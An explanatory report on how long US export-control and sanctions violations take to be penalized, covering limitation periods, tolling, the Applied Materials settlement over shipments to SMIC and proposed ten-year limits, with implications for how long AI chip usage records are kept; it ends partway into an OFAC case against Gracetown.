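# How long export-control and sanctions violations take to come to light, and what that means for keeping AI chip records

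## Who enforces these laws, and the dates between a violation and a penalty

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Economic sanctions are laws against doing business with particular countries, companies or people. The United States has both, and its agencies often announce a penalty years after the shipment or payment that broke the rules. Part of that time passes before the government notices the violation, and the rest goes into investigating and settling it.

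This delay matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because advanced AI chips are subject to US export controls, and a buyer can break those controls long after the chip has left the factory, for example by passing it on to a forbidden customer. A *usage record* is a stored entry about what an AI chip did, where or for whom, kept on the chip itself or by the company that operates it. It might contain only a serial number, a data centre, a customer and a date, but it could help prove a violation if somebody still has it when investigators ask. The *retention period* is how long the keeper must hold the record before deleting it. If that period is too short, the record can be deleted before anyone knows to look for it.

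### The agencies and their statutes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. These include AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the detailed rules it issues under that act, the Export Administration Regulations. The rules still apply once goods are abroad. Sending a US-made machine from South Korea to China is a "reexport" and can need a licence, just as a shipment from California would.

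BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified US-controlled items without a licence. The government can list a party when it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy. The licence requirement covers a few kinds of goods for some parties and everything under the regulations for others. BIS can act faster by telling a single exporter, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain sales.

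The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions. Most of its programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat freeze property and forbid transactions. An OFAC case may concern a bank transfer, an insurance policy or a software subscription, with no goods crossing a border. Sanctions still overlap with export controls. For example, the seller of a US-made server that ends up in Iran can be in trouble with both agencies.

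Only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases under the two statutes, usually through one of its regional US Attorney's Offices. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which means roughly that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS and OFAC do not have to prove wilfulness in a civil case, so a company that honestly misread the rules can still owe a very large penalty.

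The papers published with BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describe the steps in a civil export-control case. BIS sends the company a charging letter that lists each alleged violation. The company has 30 days to answer and may demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, on loan from the Coast Guard. If it does not answer, it loses by default. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also bar the company from exporting. If the two sides settle first, the public tends to see the charges, the company's agreement and the penalty all at once.

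A civil settlement becomes public when the case is over, but a criminal case usually becomes public at the indictment or arrest, before any trial or sentence. A four-year delay to a settlement and a four-year delay to an indictment therefore describe cases at different stages.

### Six dates and four lags

A full chronology of a case would include six dates: the first violation, the last violation, when the company discovered the problem, when the agency learned of it, the formal start of the case (such as a charging letter or an indictment) and the public outcome. Published cases nearly always give the first two and the last, but the other three are harder to find. An agency has little reason to publish the date a tip arrived, and the date a company discovered the problem can be unclear because the company may have known every fact about a shipment without knowing that it was illegal.

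Four intervals follow from these dates. The *first-violation lag* is the time from the earliest violation in a case to the public penalty or charge, and the *last-violation lag* is the time from the latest violation to that same event. The *discovery lag* is the time from a violation until somebody learns of it, and since the company and the government may learn of it years apart, a figure for it means little unless it comes with a name attached. *Processing time* is what remains, from discovery to the public penalty or charge. The intervals add up in two ways:

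first-violation lag = duration of the conduct + last-violation lag

first-violation lag = discovery lag of the first violation + processing time

Suppose a company ships forbidden goods once a month for three years, and the government finds out on the day of the last shipment and settles with the company two years later. The last-violation lag is two years and the first-violation lag is five. The government's discovery lag is three years for the first shipment and zero for the last.

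The government must start its case within a set time after a violation, called the *limitation period*. This is five years for the export-control violations discussed below and ten years for most sanctions violations since April 2024. Each shipment is a separate violation with its own period, so whether the government still has a case usually depends on the date of the last violation. In the example, the agency can run out of time to punish the oldest shipments and still bring a case over the newest.

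The first violation matters more for record-keeping, because useful records go back at least that far. An investigator who wants to charge all 36 shipments needs evidence about the first one, and an investigator who charges only the recent shipments may still want records of the early ones to show how the arrangement began and who approved it.

In the best case, a record needs to last only until investigators find the violation. They can then demand documents by subpoena, a legal order to hand them over, and a recipient who destroys them after that risks prosecution. But a subpoena applies only to the party that receives it, so a data-centre operator or freight company that nobody has contacted yet may innocently keep deleting old files on schedule until investigators reach it.

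### Applied Materials, from first violation to settlement

Applied Materials, of Santa Clara, California, makes machines that other companies use to make chips. Its products include ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. One large customer was the partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. According to BIS, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020.

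In spring 2020 the company's trade-compliance staff began preparing in case the US government restricted sales to SMIC. Under their proposed "dual-build" process, the plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build an implanter's core modules and ship them with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test the modules and send them to China. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for certain sales to SMIC, including these modules. The next day a managing director told employees to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December.

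The plan rested on the compliance staff's mistaken belief that enough work in South Korea would "substantially transform" the equipment and make it foreign-made, beyond the reach of the export rules. That test comes from customs law and is not in the Export Administration Regulations. The company turned it into a checklist. Its software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block by hand whenever a shipment met the checklist. Meanwhile, from October 2020 to June 2022, the company was applying to BIS for licences to send the same kind of equipment to SMIC directly from Gloucester. BIS could see from the applications that SMIC wanted the machines, but it is not clear from the order whether anyone at the agency knew at the time that they were arriving by way of South Korea.

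BIS charged 56 violations, comprising 54 completed shipments and two attempts. The earliest was an attempted reexport on or about 8 November 2020, after the letter but before the Entity List decision. The completed shipments left South Korea between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022, 11 of them in October 2021. The last violation was the second attempt, on or about 18 July 2022. The equipment in all 56 charges was worth about $126 million.

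The public could first have learned of an inquiry on 12 October 2022, from Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2022), a notice to investors. The notice was mostly about sales the company expected to lose under new export rules, but one sentence disclosed that the company had "recently received a subpoena" from the US Attorney's Office for Massachusetts about certain shipments to customers in China. A later company filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US continues to investigate Applied Materials for doing business with Chinese entities*, dated the subpoena to August 2022, which was within about six weeks of the last charged violation.

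The press took the matter up thirteen months after the October 2022 filing had made it public. On 16 November 2023, Freifeld (2023), in *Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC*, reported for Reuters that the company was under criminal investigation, citing three people familiar with the matter. A fuller text of the story, Reuters' *US chip gear maker Applied Materials under criminal probe for shipments*, included the route through South Korea and said that national-security prosecutors in Boston had the case. One of the sources spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment, well above the total that BIS eventually charged. When asked about the investigation on an earnings call that day, an executive referred to the October 2022 filing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023).

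BIS's first known subpoena to Applied Materials also dates from November 2023. In February 2024 the company received a second subpoena from the US Attorney and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. Both February subpoenas appear in the filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials receives multiple subpoenas from US government agencies over shipments*. BIS sent another in May, which the company disclosed within the month (Singh, 2024, *Applied Materials says received subpoena from US commerce department*). The matter was still open in the annual report for the year to 26 October 2025, in which Applied Materials wrote that it had continued to receive related subpoenas and could not predict the outcome.

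The case ended on 11 February 2026. Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that the company settled with BIS for $252.5 million and that the Justice Department and the SEC closed their inquiries without action. In the settlement, the company admitted the conduct, agreed to two audits of its export compliance, and accepted a three-year export ban, which BIS suspended on condition that the company pay the penalty and complete the audits. BIS (2026) described the penalty as the second-highest in its history and, at twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

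The company paid the civil maximum and faced no criminal charge. The Justice Department has not explained why it didn't prosecute, and readers of the settlement differ on how innocent the mistake was. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". In the order itself, however, BIS repeatedly calls the company's position a misunderstanding of the rules. If prosecutors took the same view, they would have had trouble proving wilfulness, which hardly mattered for the civil penalty.

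| Date | Event | Years after the first charged violation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2020 | BIS sends the is-informed letter | 0.1 before |
| 8 November 2020 | First charged violation (an attempt) | 0 |
| 18 December 2020 | BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List | 0.1 |
| 23 March 2021 | First completed shipment | 0.4 |
| 3 June 2022 | Last completed shipment | 1.6 |
| 18 July 2022 | Last charged violation (an attempt) | 1.7 |
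| August 2022 | First known subpoena, from the US Attorney | about 1.8 |
| 12 October 2022 | The company discloses the subpoena | 1.9 |
| 16 November 2023 | Reuters reports a criminal investigation | 3.0 |
| November 2023 | First known BIS subpoena | about 3.0 |
| February 2024 | Subpoenas from the US Attorney and the SEC | about 3.3 |
| May 2024 | Second known BIS subpoena | about 3.5 |
| 11 February 2026 | Settlement with BIS | 5.3 |

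The penalty came about 5.3 years after the first violation and about 3.6 years after the last, so the conduct lasted about 1.7 years. Counting only completed shipments would change the two lags to 4.9 and 3.7 years. The midpoint of the 56 violation dates falls in late October 2021, so a typical charged violation was about 4.3 years old when the penalty came.

The discovery lag for the first violation was at most about 21 months, because the government knew enough to issue a subpoena in August 2022. It may have been a good deal shorter. The BIS case number, EE/01755997/21, appears to end in a year. If BIS opened its file in 2021, the government suspected something within 14 months of the first violation, while the shipments were still going out. This is a guess, because the order does not explain the numbering. Processing time was at least three and a half years, counting from the subpoena,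 and more than four if the guess is right. Either way, most of the delay came after discovery.

It hardly makes sense to give a date when the company discovered the violations, because its staff arranged every shipment and, by the account BIS accepted, believed each one was legal. The order does not mention a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation to the agency in the hope of a lower penalty.

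The settlement also came close to the end of the five-year limitation period. On 11 February 2026 the November 2020 attempt was already more than five years old, and the first completed shipment would have turned five 40 days later. Applied Materials waived any limitation defence in the settlement. The published papers show no sign of an earlier tolling agreement (a written promise by the party under investigation not to count a stated time towards the limitation period), though one may well have existed. Without one, BIS stood to lose more charges from late March, which would be a good reason to settle in February.

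BIS built the case largely on the company's own documents, some of which predated the first violation. The order includes an email of 25 September 2020 in which the compliance staff told senior executives that SMIC had become a restricted customer. That email was a little under two years old when the first known subpoena arrived and 5.4 years old at the settlement. According to BIS, the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company. Investigators depend more on written records when the people involved have left.

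Based on the schedule of charges, if the company had deleted its shipping records after one year, the records of at least 13 of the 54 completed shipments would have been gone before the August 2022 subpoena. If it had kept records for two years, all of them would have survived until then. But if another firm had held the records and heard nothing from investigators until BIS sent its first known subpoena in November 2023, a two-year retention period would have preserved records only back to November 2021. The records of at least 33 of the 54 shipments would have been lost.

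## The ten-year limit for sanctions and the five-year limit for export controls

In April 2024, Congress doubled the limitation period for most sanctions violations from five years to ten and left the period for export-control violations at five. Applied Materials settled with BIS 40 days before the fifth anniversary of its first completed shipment to SMIC. If that shipment had violated sanctions instead of export controls, the government would have had until March 2031 to start a case.

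### Section 3111

Before then, the same general time limits applied to sanctions and export-control violations. Under 28 U.S.C. 2462, the government has five years to start proceedings for a civil fine, penalty or forfeiture, unless Congress has set a different period. 18 U.S.C. 3282 sets the same limit for most federal crimes. Sanctions cases fell under these general rules because neither IEEPA nor the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), a 1917 law behind the US embargo on Cuba, had a limit of its own.

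On 24 April 2024 President Biden signed H.R. 815, an emergency spending package that included the 21st Century Peace through Strength Act. Section 3111 of that act, which took effect immediately, put a ten-year limit into both sanctions statutes, IEEPA (at 50 U.S.C. 1705(d)) and TWEA (at 50 U.S.C. 4315(d)).

The civil and criminal parts of the text both appear in a law-firm note by Braverman and Wong (2024), *Congress Doubles Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations*. In a civil case, the government must start its action "within 10 years after the latest date of the violation". OFAC can do that by issuing a finding of violation or a pre-penalty notice, which tells a company what penalty the agency proposes. In a criminal case, a grand jury must return an indictment, or prosecutors must file an information (a charge without a grand jury), within ten years of the latest date of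 the offence. Both limits apply only to starting a case, so if OFAC issues a pre-penalty notice in the ninth year, the public may not hear of a penalty until the eleventh or twelfth.

A few of OFAC's smaller programmes appear to have kept the five-year limit, according to another law-firm note, published by JD Supra. Congress did not amend the laws they rest on, which are the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act and the Clean Diamond Trade Act.

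### Which older violations the change reached

Section 3111 does not address violations that happened before it became law, and for three months lawyers had to guess how the agencies would treat them. Lewis, Kadel and colleagues, in *New U.S. Law Extends Statute of Limitations for Sanctions Violations*, contrasted this with the defence act for 2021, in which Congress gave the SEC ten years instead of five to recover illegal profits and expressly applied the longer period to pending cases. Braverman and Wong thought defendants, particularly in criminal cases, might invoke the Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which make punishment harsher after the event, to challenge any use of the new limit for older conduct.

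Under OFAC's *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations*, issued on 22 July 2024, the ten-year limit applies to every violation that was not already time-barred (too old to pursue) on 24 April 2024. In practice, that means violations after 24 April 2019.

Suppose a company made two payments to a sanctioned bank, one on 23 April 2019 and one on 25 April 2019. The five-year limit for the first payment expired on 23 April 2024, the day before the president signed the act. OFAC could no longer pursue that payment, and the new law did not change that. The second payment's limit had a day left at the signing, so its deadline moved from 25 April 2024 to 25 April 2029. A payment on 24 April 2019 would fall exactly on the cutoff date, and OFAC's wording excludes it from the extension.

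The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for criminal cases in *Stogner v. California* (2003). It held that a legislature cannot revive a prosecution after the original limitations period has expired, and it distinguished this from extending a period that is still running. OFAC's guidance does not bind the courts, so a company could still contest OFAC's reading in a civil case, but it would probably lose.

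OFAC therefore can't yet look back ten years. Tolling agreements aside, it can newly pursue only sanctions violations that occurred since April 2019. That gave it a reach of five years on the day of the signing and gives it about 7.6 years by 5 December 2026. It will have the full ten only in April 2029, so the cases published so far can't show how long the delays will become once OFAC can use the whole period.

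### The arguments over a longer limit

The Treasury had asked for the change. Lewis and colleagues cite a Senate Banking Committee hearing of 31 May 2023 at which a Treasury official said that complex cross-border investigations needed more time. The official also argued that a longer limit would deter violations and show institutions how much compliance mattered. The sponsors of a 2026 export-control bill made a similar case in Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), citing shell companies, complex networks and schemes that run for years.

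These arguments concern different parts of the delay. A shell company that hides the real buyer lengthens the discovery lag, while a foreign bank that takes a year to hand over its records lengthens the processing time. In the Applied Materials case, the five years nearly ran out even though prosecutors had issued a subpoena in the second year. That supports the official's point about investigations. But the approaching deadline may also have pushed BIS to finish, and with a ten-year limit it might have taken longer.

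The argument from deterrence has some support from Braverman and Wong, who advise companies. They write that some firms that knew or feared they had broken the rules used to keep quiet and bet that the five years would run out before they were caught. A longer limit makes that bet less likely to succeed. As an invented example, if investigators had a one-in-ten chance each year of finding a given violation, a silent company would have a 59% chance of getting through five years undetected and a 35% chance of getting through ten. In practice, the yearly chance probably falls as a violation ages and evidence becomes harder to find, in which case the second five years would add less deterrence than the first.

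One of several objections from companies and their lawyers is that evidence is lost over time, as employees leave or forget and businesses throw out their files. Braverman and Wong expect that many companies will lack adequate records to show that they complied so far back. This can hurt an innocent company, which may need an old licence or customer check to show that a transaction was lawful. Banks had a similar problem. Lewis and colleagues note that the Bank Secrecy Act generally requires banks to keep records for only five years, and section 3111 did not change that.

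The usual reply is that the government has to prove its case, so lost evidence hurts the government too. OFAC can also require companies to keep documents for longer, and it announced in its July 2024 guidance that it would extend its recordkeeping rule to ten years. A longer rule is a decent answer for documents, but it can't preserve an employee's memory of why somebody approved a shipment nine years earlier. At Applied Materials, the responsible staff had left before the settlement.

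A second complaint is that a company now spends ten years at risk for a mistake it may not know it made, and a mistake that repeats every month can build up a larger penalty. Defenders of the longer limit can answer that a company that finds a violation can report it and resolve the matter. The change is also smaller than it looks for companies already under investigation. According to JD Supra, OFAC often insists on tolling agreements during settlement talks, and prosecutors often bring charges such as conspiracy that cover conduct more than five years old.

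That reply applies to companies that know about their violations, but barely applies to those that don't. Even a cooperative company loses something. Lewis and colleagues point out that OFAC will have less need to ask for tolling agreements, which companies had used to narrow an investigation or to show cooperation and seek leniency.

Acquisitions also become more expensive. The agencies can hold a buyer responsible for what the acquired company did before the sale, so a careful buyer has to check as far back as the agencies can bring cases. Checking ten years costs more and takes longer than checking five, and it gives the two sides more to argue about when they negotiate warranties (the seller's contractual promises that it has obeyed the law). The best answer to this objection is that somebody has to bear the cost of old violations. If a sale wiped out liability for them, an offender could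 escape penalties by selling the business. A buyer that asks about old violations can at least demand a warranty or a lower price.

Braverman and Wong also worried about deals that had already closed. A buyer might have checked the previous five years, as was normal, and now be liable for something older. OFAC's guidance, which came out seven weeks after their note, largely solved this problem. For example, a company that bought a competitor in June 2022 might have checked the competitor's sales back to June 2017. Under OFAC's reading, the time limit has already expired for any violation before 24 April 2019, so the check went back far enough to cover every sanctions violation whose limit section 3111 extended. The same is true of any purchase before April 2024 in which the buyer went back five years.

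### Why AI chip cases kept the five-year limit

Congress applied section 3111 only to IEEPA and TWEA. ECRA is a separate statute with its own penalties (50 U.S.C. 4819) but no limitation period of its own, so civil cases under it still fall under the five-year limit in 28 U.S.C. 2462. Braverman and Wong concluded at the time that the limit for ECRA had not changed, as did JD Supra. Neither note gives a reason for the omission. Congress may have left ECRA out only because the Treasury, which had asked for more time, does not administer it.

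If a dealer ships restricted AI chips to China without a licence, BIS and prosecutors ordinarily have five years to start an export-control case.

Some of BIS's work does rest on IEEPA. A JD Supra note lists the agency's rules on information and communications technology supply chains, which restrict foreign technology coming into the United States, and parts of both the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. The note says the ten-year limit would "potentially" extend to these rules. The export rules as a whole also rested on IEEPA in the years before ECRA became law in August 2018. That doesn't help BIS now, because shipments from that period were already more than five years old in April 2024.

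| Statute | What it mainly covers | Limitation period |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Most OFAC sanctions; some BIS rules, including those on technology supply chains | 10 years |
| TWEA | Sanctions on Cuba | 10 years |
| Kingpin Act, Antiterrorism Act, Clean Diamond Trade Act | Smaller OFAC programmes | 5 years |
| ECRA | Exports of civilian and dual-use goods, including AI chips | 5 years |
| Arms Export Control Act | Exports of military goods, under the State Department | 5 years |

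How long the government has to start a case can therefore depend on where the chip was sent. If a US dealer knowingly sent a server full of AI chips to Iran on 1 February 2024, in breach of both sets of rules, BIS would have until 1 February 2029 to start its case and OFAC until 1 February 2034. If the dealer had instead sent the server to a Chinese company that was not under sanctions, there would usually be no OFAC case, and the government's time to act would run out in 2029.

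The split also produces an odd result within technology policy. Braverman and Wong expected the ten-year limit to cover the rules that the Treasury was then drafting under IEEPA for US investment abroad. If they were right, the government would have twice as long to bring a case against an investor who illegally funded a Chinese chip designer as against an exporter who illegally sold chips to that designer.

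### Attempts to extend the limit for export controls

On 6 April 2026, Representatives Ryan Mackenzie, a Republican from Pennsylvania, and Joaquin Castro, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a one-section bill to close the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8202* (2026) would add a ten-year limit to ECRA for both civil and criminal cases, and a charging letter would count as the start of a civil case.

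H.R. 8202 is close to section 3111 in wording, but the civil period in section 3111 runs from "the latest date of the violation", while the bill's civil half uses only "the date of the violation". The bill's criminal half keeps the longer phrase. This makes no difference for a single shipment. The drafters may not have intended anything by the change, but if a violation lasts for months, such as leaving controlled technical files open to a foreign company, a defence lawyer could argue that Congress chose the different wording on purpose and that the civil period starts on an earlier day.

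The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 on 22 April to send H.R. 8202 to the full House, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The same day, it approved several other bills on export enforcement, including measures to raise civil penalties, reward whistleblowers, post more export-control officers abroad and improve BIS's computer systems. Whistleblowers and officers could help BIS find violations sooner, whereas H.R. 8202 would only give it longer to act on them.

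By June the bill had not moved past the committee vote, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8202* (2026), an entry on a legislation-tracking site. That month Mackenzie tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have added the wording of H.R. 8202 to the House version.

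The House almost certainly never voted on the amendment. The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, and House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list published by Republican floor staff, gives the sponsors and results of those that did. The entries are numbered up to 320, and none is Mackenzie's or concerns limitation periods. Number 43 is missing, so the list does not completely rule out a vote. ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July.

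On 7 August, Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a Senate version, S. 5380. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), has the same operative wording as the House bill. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Bill Texts* (2026), showed the bill with the Senate Banking Committee and no further action by mid-August.

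The last chance in 2026 is the final defence bill, which negotiators from the two chambers were still putting together in early December. In November, lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By 4 December, party and committee leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

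Neither news report mentions a longer limitation period. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so it could still include the ten-year limit, though there is no public sign that it does. The omission from the news reports is weak evidence, because a short change to a limitation period is easy to miss beside a ban on Nvidia's best chips. Braverman and Wong described section 3111 itself as "tucked away" in a spending bill. If negotiators leave the ten-year limit out, BIS will still have five years, and supporters will need a new bill once this Congress ends in January 2027.

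H.R. 8202, Mackenzie's amendment and S. 5380 would not revive expired cases. Like section 3111, they have no clause on older conduct. If BIS followed OFAC's reading, the longer limit would cover only violations less than five years old on the day the president signed it into law. Under *Stogner*, Congress could not revive expired criminal cases. It could probably revive expired civil cases if it said so clearly, but a court is unlikely to infer this from a law that doesn't mention them.

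The timing of an extension matters for AI chips because the main controls on them are recent. BIS issued its first broad rule against exporting advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. As of December 2026, no violation of that rule is five years old, and the earliest will be in October 2027. If an extension becomes law before then, the government will have ten years from each violation to bring a case. If Congress waits until October 2028, it will be too late to bring cases over violations from the rule's first year, except where a suspect has signed a tolling agreement.

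## When the limitation clock starts, stops and pauses

The five-year limitation period for export controls and the ten-year period for most sanctions both start on the day of the violation, even if nobody in government knows about it. The clock stops when an agency or a grand jury formally starts a case, sometimes long before the public hears of it. Until then, a signed agreement or a court order can pause the clock.

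### Why the clock starts at the violation

In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a "discovery rule" for civil penalties, under which the five-year limit in 28 U.S.C. 2462 would start only when the SEC discovered a fraud or reasonably could have done so. The SEC had sought penalties in April 2008 from two managers at an investment adviser, alleging that they let one favoured investor exploit a mutual fund's out-of-date prices while assuring everyone else that they did not tolerate the practice. It said the fraud ran from 1999 to August 2002, so without the discovery rule it was about eight months late. An appeals court had accepted the SEC's argument for the rule.

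The limitation period runs from the date when a claim "first accrued", and in ordinary usage a claim accrues when it comes into existence. Chief Justice Roberts explained why the discovery rule, an exception that courts had made for fraud victims, did not fit the government. Private people have no reason to go looking for frauds against them, but that is the SEC's job, and it can demand trading records, subpoena witnesses and pay whistleblowers. Victims also sue to get their money back, whereas a civil penalty is a punishment. Roberts quoted Chief Justice Marshall's remark of 1805 that it "would be utterly repugnant to the genius of our laws" to allow penalty cases after any length of time. A discovery rule would also force courts to decide when "the Government" knew something, although agencies have hundreds of employees, overlap with one another and often refuse to hand over internal files.

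The point about investigative powers is weaker for export controls, because a trader in Malaysia who resells a server to China can often ignore a BIS subpoena, while an investment adviser in New York has to open its books on demand. BIS would still lose an argument for a discovery rule, because its civil cases fall under the same statute, which uses the same word, "accrued". Congress can write a discovery rule into a law, and Roberts cited a drug law that gives the government six years from learning the facts, but never more than ten from the act. Section 3111, the 2024 extension for sanctions, has no such rule, and neither does H.R. 8202, the bill to extend the export-control limit.

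Suppose a dealer illegally ships AI chips on 1 March 2023 and the government doesn't find out until 1 March 2029. BIS's limitation period would have expired a year earlier, on 1 March 2028.

Two exceptions might let BIS penalize a hidden violation after five years. The first would pause the clock when an offender takes extra steps to conceal what happened. The Court did not decide whether this exception exists, because the SEC had dropped that argument, but it warned judges to be very cautious about exceptions that Congress did not write. The second is in the statute, which applies the five-year limit only if the offender or the property "is found within the United States" during that time. In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), a federal judge in New York relied on those words to let a penalty case go ahead against three former executives of a Hungarian telephone company who had been abroad. If other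 courts agree, BIS may be able to penalize a foreign chip broker who never visits the United States however much time has passed, although it would have trouble collecting the penalty.

### Which act stops the clock

| Type of case | Act that stops the clock | Earlier steps that do not |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC, civil | Pre-penalty notice or finding of violation | Subpoena, settlement talks |
| BIS, civil | Charging letter | Subpoena, proposed charging letter |
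| Criminal | Indictment or information | Grand-jury subpoena, criminal complaint, arrest |

OFAC can stop the limitation clock before it has determined that a violation occurred, because its threshold for issuing a pre-penalty notice is fairly low. Under one sanctions programme's rules as they stood in August 2026, OFAC needed only "reason to believe" that a violation had occurred to issue the notice (eCFR, *Pre-Penalty Notice; settlement*), but had to determine that one had occurred to issue a finding of violation (eCFR, *Findings of Violation*).

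BIS often settles before it issues a charging letter. It sends the company a proposed letter, and the two sides negotiate over that draft. The draft does not stop the clock, so some of the charges may be too old by the time they settle. BIS deals with this by having the company waive any limitation defence, as Applied Materials did.

Prosecutors can arrest somebody on a complaint, but they must still obtain an indictment or file an information before the limitation period ends. A judge can seal an indictment to keep the suspect from fleeing, and courts have generally held that a sealed indictment stops the clock on the day the grand jury returns it. The public may not learn of the charge until after the limitation period would have ended.

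In September 2026 OFAC moved its main penalty procedures into the new Sanctions Penalties Regulations (31 CFR Part 505). This did not change the ten-year limit, which is set by statutes that OFAC cannot amend. OFAC described the new part as a consolidation of existing information in its announcement, reposted as *OFAC Consolidates Sanctions Penalties Rules, Amends Syria Terrorism List Regulations* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie also reads the rules as a record of existing practice. A follow-up rule, announced in *OFAC Overhauls Sanctions Rules, Expands Cuba and Iran Measures* (2026), took effect on 30 September and removed more than 100 duplicate subparts.

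The steps are the same as before, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a blog post in which the AI model Claude goes through the text. OFAC issues a pre-penalty notice, the recipient has 30 days to respond, and OFAC then issues a penalty notice if it still finds a violation. If it wants a formal record without a fine, it can issue a finding of violation instead. Part 505 also commits OFAC to publishing penalties and settlements at least monthly, so publication should add little delay in its cases.

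### What gives the government more time

If a company signs a tolling agreement in the fourth year that excludes 18 months from the limitation period, the agency has six and a half years to bring a case instead of five. Companies sign because an agency running out of time may bring charges on whatever evidence it has, before the company can explain itself or negotiate. Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, signing at the agency's request is a mitigating factor, which can lower the penalty, and refusing does not count against the company. BIS has similar guidelines.

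OFAC does not publish how much it reduces a penalty for signing a tolling agreement. In a case that OFAC (2026) settled in February, an unnamed American had managed four Syrian property companies between January 2018 and December 2021 and stopped only after receiving a subpoena. OFAC halved the penalty, from $7,554,000 to $3,777,000. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, attributes the reduction to a clean record and the tolling agreement. OFAC also gave "highly limited" credit for some late cooperation. The agreement probably reduced the penalty substantially, but it is impossible to separate its effect from that of the clean record.

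Hughes Hubbard also describes a settlement that same month with IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, over its dealings with two sanctioned people between 2018 and 2022. That case fell under the Kingpin Act, which appears to have kept the five-year limit. The 2018 transactions were more than seven years old at the settlement, so the school had presumably signed a tolling agreement or waived the time-limit defence, unless OFAC had issued a notice earlier. This suggests that a case can settle seven years after a violation, despite a five-year limit, when the accused party cooperates.

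Prosecutors can get more time without anyone's consent by charging a conspiracy. For the general federal conspiracy offence, 18 U.S.C. 371, the five years run from the last overt act, meaning the last step any member took to carry out the plan. If a smuggling ring sent its first chips in January 2023 and collected its last payment in June 2025, prosecutors would have until June 2030 to charge the conspiracy. They could use the first shipment as evidence of the conspiracy even though the deadline for charging that shipment separately would have passed in January 2028.

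In *Grunewald v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that covering up a finished conspiracy does not extend it, unless the cover-up was part of the original agreement. Without this limit, every effort to keep a crime secret could restart the clock. A ring that deletes its emails after the last sale has probably not given prosecutors more time, but one that planned from the start to give BIS false delivery records for years may have.

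Prosecutors who need evidence from abroad can also ask a judge to suspend the limitation period under 18 U.S.C. 3292. They must apply before the indictment and show that they have made an official request to a foreign government for the evidence and that it appears to be in that country. The suspension runs from the date of the official request until the foreign government takes its final action on it, up to a maximum of three years. A five-year period can therefore become eight years, and a ten-year period thirteen. If the foreign government finishes before the original deadline, the extension is at most six months. Judges often grant these applications without telling the suspect. BIS and OFAC cannot use section 3292 in civil cases, although they may need the same foreign bank records.

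Under 18 U.S.C. 3290, the limitation clock pauses for as long as a person is "fleeing from justice", with no maximum. Most federal appeals courts require proof that the person meant to avoid arrest or prosecution, so a broker who has always lived in Hong Kong and stays there is probably not fleeing. Prosecutors can usually avoid a dispute over whether an absent suspect fled by indicting the suspect within the normal limitation period.

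### Gracetown

On 4 December 2025, OFAC (2025) fined Gracetown, a New York property manager, $7,139,305, mostly for receiving 24 payments totalling $31,250. Gracetown managed three luxury properties in New York and Washington for the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska, who owned Gracetown until early 2018. It also collected monthly instalments that an American owed to Baufinanz, another Deripaska company, and spent them on the properties. OFAC sanctioned Deripaska on 6 April 2018 and notified Gracetown by certified mail. Gracetown kept collecting the instalments from 24 April 2018 until 7 May 2020.

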